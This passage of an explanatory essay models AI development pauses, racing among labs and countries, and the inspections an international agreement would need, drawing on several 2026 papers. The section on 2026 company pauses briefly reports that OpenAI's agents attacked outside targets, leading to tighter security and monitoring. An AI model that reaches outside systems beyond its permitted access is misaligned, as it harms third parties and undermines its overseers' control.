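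He also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. A surgeon asks the patient before a dangerous operation, whereas a superintelligence launch would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused it. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. If he is right, a majority-consent rule would permit a launch only if the risk were below 1 percent, close to the earlier threshold for humanity's long-run survival.

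## Delay when rivals keep going

The thresholds so far assume that humanity decides as a whole whether to delay. But a company can hold back only its own models, and a government can restrain only the companies within its reach. Because rivals keep advancing the frontier when one developer pauses, a single company or country may be unable to bring about a year's delay, even if that delay would be worthwhile for the world.

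### What one developer's year achieves

Suppose the dangerous period has a cumulative hazard of 0.4, as in the earlier example, the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and each year of research removes 5 percent of the dangerous period's hazard. If everyone waits a year, the dangerous period's hazard falls by 0.02 and the wait adds 0.001 of background hazard, so the total falls by 0.019.

Suppose only the leading developer waits a year, and its closest rival is three months behind. The rival reaches the frontier after three months and then pushes it forward, so the leader's wait delays the frontier by only three months. The total hazard falls by a little under 0.005, a quarter of the reduction from a shared delay.

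The pause also gives the lead to the rival, who may be less careful. If the rival's approach is just 1.2 percent more dangerous than the leader's, the gain from pausing disappears. If it is 10 percent more dangerous, the pause raises the total hazard by about 0.035.

The faster safety research reduces the hazard, the more careless a rival can be before a pause does harm. At Gan's rate of 8.3 percent a month, three months of research remove about 23 percent of the later hazard, so the rival could be up to 29 percent more dangerous before the pause did harm. These figures assume that the rival adopts the safety methods researchers find in those three months, and the pause has no benefit if the rival ignores them.

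### Why developers go faster than they want to

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. Its model is one of several from 2026 in which every developer would prefer a slower race but none slows down.

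*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models stronger. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's value, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

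Let V be the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove if every lab took it. With N labs, a lab that slows down alone removes only V/N. In exchange it receives its profits a month later, which costs it a fraction r of their value, and it becomes less likely to win the prize. It accepts the delay only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds. Multiplying by N gives V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π. With Gan's values, a month of delay has to remove hazard of at least 0.083 before a racing lab accepts it. If the labs decided together, the condition would be V ≥ r, or 0.0025, because one of them wins the prize however late they all arrive. Provided V rises with the share spent on research, the labs therefore race faster than they would jointly choose.

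In the equilibrium of Gan's model, each lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the dangerous period lasts 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profits would cut the share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the rule lowers it to about 4 percent. Gan set the competition parameter, κ, so that the labs would choose 50 percent. The model therefore shows how strong competition must be to explain such a race, but it isn't evidence that competition is that strong.

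One lab acting alone can achieve only part of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring. If it cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the way to the level under the common rule. With three labs, a small cut by one makes its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps anyway. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up.

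Making labs use more of their computing power for safety doesn't solve the problem either. If every lab has to use 25 percent for safety, the labs raise their research share to 75 percent and the risk is still 54 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

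In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and the industry puts a larger share into speed when there are more firms. Dziuda, a coauthor, explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that firms in a large enough market race even though they expect to lose from the arrival of AGI, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they had taken part.

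Suppose, with invented numbers, that the race has a 40 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −100 to each firm, and that each firm's chance of the prize is worth 30. Every firm expects to lose 10 and would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces most of the danger and gives up its chance at the prize. Dropping out is better for the firm only if it brings the chance of catastrophe below 10 percent.

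*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed and each choose when to stop for good. The hazard comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built. A firm keeps going as long as another step raises its profits by a larger proportion than the hazard that step adds.

Suppose another year of development raises a firm's profits by 3 percent through better products and by another 5 percent through customers it takes from an equally advanced rival. Together, the firms gain only the 3 percent, because the customers move from one firm to the other. Both would do best if they stopped once the hazard reached 3 percent a year. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they instead keep advancing the frontier until the hazard is above 3 percent, though at most 8 percent.

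If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, there is no such limit. A firm that stops first loses customers to a rival that hasn't noticed, and the rival keeps adding to the hazard in the meantime. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which catastrophe is certain. Fudenberg and Koh find that every equilibrium also ends in catastrophe if each firm thinks it sufficiently likely that the other will never stop.

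### Whether a greater danger slows the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race to deploy AGI has begun, the threat of a worse catastrophe doesn't make developers slow down. In the paper's model, two players decide when to deploy, and the winner takes almost everything. If either deploys a system that fails, both are ruined. Each player therefore faces the possible loss whether it deploys or waits, so the loss cancels when the player compares the two options. Tan concludes that making developers liable for a catastrophe or sharing the winner's prize could delay deployment.

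*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite result. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, and safety improves at a fixed rate. A catastrophe can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, and the firms may race only because each expects the other to.

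Pacing is better for both firms if the average yearly hazard from racing is greater than roughly the yearly growth that pacing gives up. Suppose that racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and that safety improves at half that speed. Keeping pace with safety then gives up 5 percentage points of growth a year, so both firms do better by pacing if racing carries an average hazard above about 5 percent a year.

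The two models differ on the effect of holding back. In Tan's, the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting removes none of the danger. In the other model, the rival sees the restraint and has a reason to match it, so a larger danger makes restraint more attractive. Tan's result is more convincing for the last weeks of a race, when nobody has time to respond. Earlier, much depends on how well developers can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models for longer, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

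### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down on its own after its agents attacked outside targets in July 2026. In August, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

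OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products during the longer hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A hold that began right after the July attack would have lasted about six weeks, which by Lifland's estimate would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. OpenAI's pauses therefore probably delayed its own next models by some weeks and the frontier as a whole by very little.

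They were also far shorter than the delays in the models. Two weeks is about 4 percent of Gan's twelve-month pause and 3 percent of the 1.3 years that Bostrom often recommends for the sake of people alive today. Even if all frontier development had stopped for those two weeks, safety research at Gan's optimistic rate would have lowered the risk in his model only from 75 percent to about 74 percent.

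This comparison understates what the pauses may have achieved, because OpenAI was fixing known weaknesses. Closing a hole through which agents can reach outside computers might greatly reduce the hazard in two weeks, if the repair works. But we can infer little from such a repair about what a year of research on unsolved problems would do.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The race models make this unsurprising, because a company that makes such a promise alone loses customers and removes only part of the danger.

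### Progress stored up during a pause

Companies may keep building data centres during a pause in development, so they have more computing power when they resume. In Gan's scenario, the extra computing power doubles the speed of research after a one-year pause.

The table shows how the growth of computing power assumed in *Agreements Have a Clock* affects the 18-month dangerous period. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range.

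| Length of the pause | Length of the dangerous period afterwards | Time spent in the upper half of the range | Delay at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 2.9 months | – |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 2.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 1.4 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 0.8 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause delays the most capable systems by only about five months. If safety knowledge grows steadily with time, researchers therefore gain only about five months of extra progress before those systems arrive. Delaying the systems by a full year requires a pause of almost two years.

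Better algorithms can reduce the net delay even further. Suppose researchers keep looking for more efficient training methods during a one-year pause, and their findings double the speed of research again. The lab then restarts at four times its old speed and completes the period in 6.5 months. It finishes about two weeks later than it would have without a pause.

A shorter dangerous period reduces exposure to state hazard, but it also gives people less time to notice a warning and act on it. After a two-year pause, AI passes through the upper half of the range in six weeks, which is hardly enough time to investigate one serious incident. A pause is therefore worth more if it comes with a limit on the speed of development afterwards.

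### Spending a lead on safety

Some people think that a leader can afford to slow down without any agreement. A rival that is six months behind may need much longer than six months to catch up, because part of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy once the leader stops. If u is the ratio of copied progress to the rival's own progress, Gan's simplest formula is

catch-up time = lag × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

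A rival that copies nothing catches up in 6 months. One that copies half its progress needs about 8 months, and one that copies four-fifths needs about 12.

Gan then simulates a leader six months ahead of a follower who never slows down. The follower does half as much for safety as the leader does at full speed. The results differ between two versions of the simulation. In one, the danger from both countries ends when the leader completes the dangerous period, for example because the leader's AI can defend against the follower's. In the other, the follower carries on through its own dangerous period.

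| Leader's policy | Shortest time in which the follower could catch up | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
| Full speed, with 25% of computing power for safety, taken from customers | 9.9 months | 57% | 99% |
| 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
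| 12-month pause, with the research budget moved to safety | None left | 29% | 94% |
| Monthly risk cap | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |
| Lag on research models | 3.9 months | 87% | 97% |

The first column of risks supports using a lead to delay. Moving computing power from customers to safety removes 23 percentage points of risk without reducing the leader's lead. Slowing down throughout the period removes 39 points and still leaves a margin of 4.5 months. Protecting its research better would give the leader more time to delay. If the follower could copy only half as fast, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and the risk would fall to 18 percent.

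The risk cap and the lag do harm because they slow the leader mainly near the end. The follower then catches up while both have their most dangerous systems, so the world faces two large hazards at once. A rule that makes a single developer safer can therefore increase the total risk.

If the follower carries on, almost nothing the leader does alone helps much. Its twelve-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. If the leader doesn't pause but the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk is also 94 percent. Pausing and sharing together lower it to 47 percent, so in this version each helps much more when combined with the other. The case for using a lead to pause rests on the assumption that whoever finishes first can make everyone else's AI safe. Nobody knows whether that is true, and a government that believed it would also have a strong reason to hurry.

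### Whether delay needs an agreement

Others think only an international agreement can make a long delay worthwhile. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition of countries that would hold back frontier AI until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. The coalition would restrict research that advances frontier AI or could undermine the agreement's inspections. These restrictions would help prevent the fast restart that better algorithms make possible.

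In Gan's simulation, if the first country to finish ends the danger, a short joint pause is only slightly safer than the leader pausing alone. The risk is 27 percent when both countries pause for 12 months and 29 percent when only the leader does. An agreement helps more by allowing a longer pause. A leader acting alone can pause for only 12 months before losing its lead, whereas a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent. But if the follower later carries on through its own dangerous period, the risk after the same joint pause is 79 percent, so the agreement would also have to make the follower's development safer.

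In a 2024 passage that appears in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Aschenbrenner dismissed the hope for a treaty, arguing that arms control would be extremely unstable in a close race because one side could too easily break out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so a country that counts on staying ahead may overestimate what it gains by racing.

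Gan's model puts a timescale on Aschenbrenner's worry. During a joint pause, the visible gap between the countries stays the same, but growing computing power lets a secret programme close it faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who reliably find violations within ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow after a year.

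To see how much inspection this requires, Gan assigns invented values to each outcome. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if they race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) = 32 percent

Keeping the chance at 32 percent gets more expensive as the time available shrinks. After two years, inspectors must be able to find violations about twice as fast as at the start. Each country will spend no more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. With Gan's assumed costs, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. It lasts 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, and 25.5 months if the follower also has to match the leader's safety research. If a country needs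 two months to restart its programme after a warning, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months.

The dates depend on values that nobody has measured. Gan also assumes that a country loses something vital as soon as its rival passes the paused frontier. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass the frontier, but the leader restarts as planned at month 36 and still completes the dangerous period first. If only finishing first matters, cheating gains the follower much less.

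An agreement would be harder for two equally matched countries. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. At Gan's assumed costs, no agreement between them would work even at the start, but halving the cost of inspections would make one possible.

A very high risk can also weaken an agreement. If racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to keep waiting, because restarting would probably kill everyone. The threat to restart then doesn't deter the rival from cheating. In Gan's scenario, this threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and inspections become too expensive after 10.4 months, so an agreement works only for the about four months in between.

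The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause, in which the United States and China would stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Over those five years, growing computing power and better algorithms would greatly shorten the time inspectors have to catch a secret programme. The two countries could limit this by agreeing to stop adding computing power, or by tightening inspections every year. Either measure would have to be part of the original deal, because a country that has quietly become able to break out has less reason to accept stricter terms.
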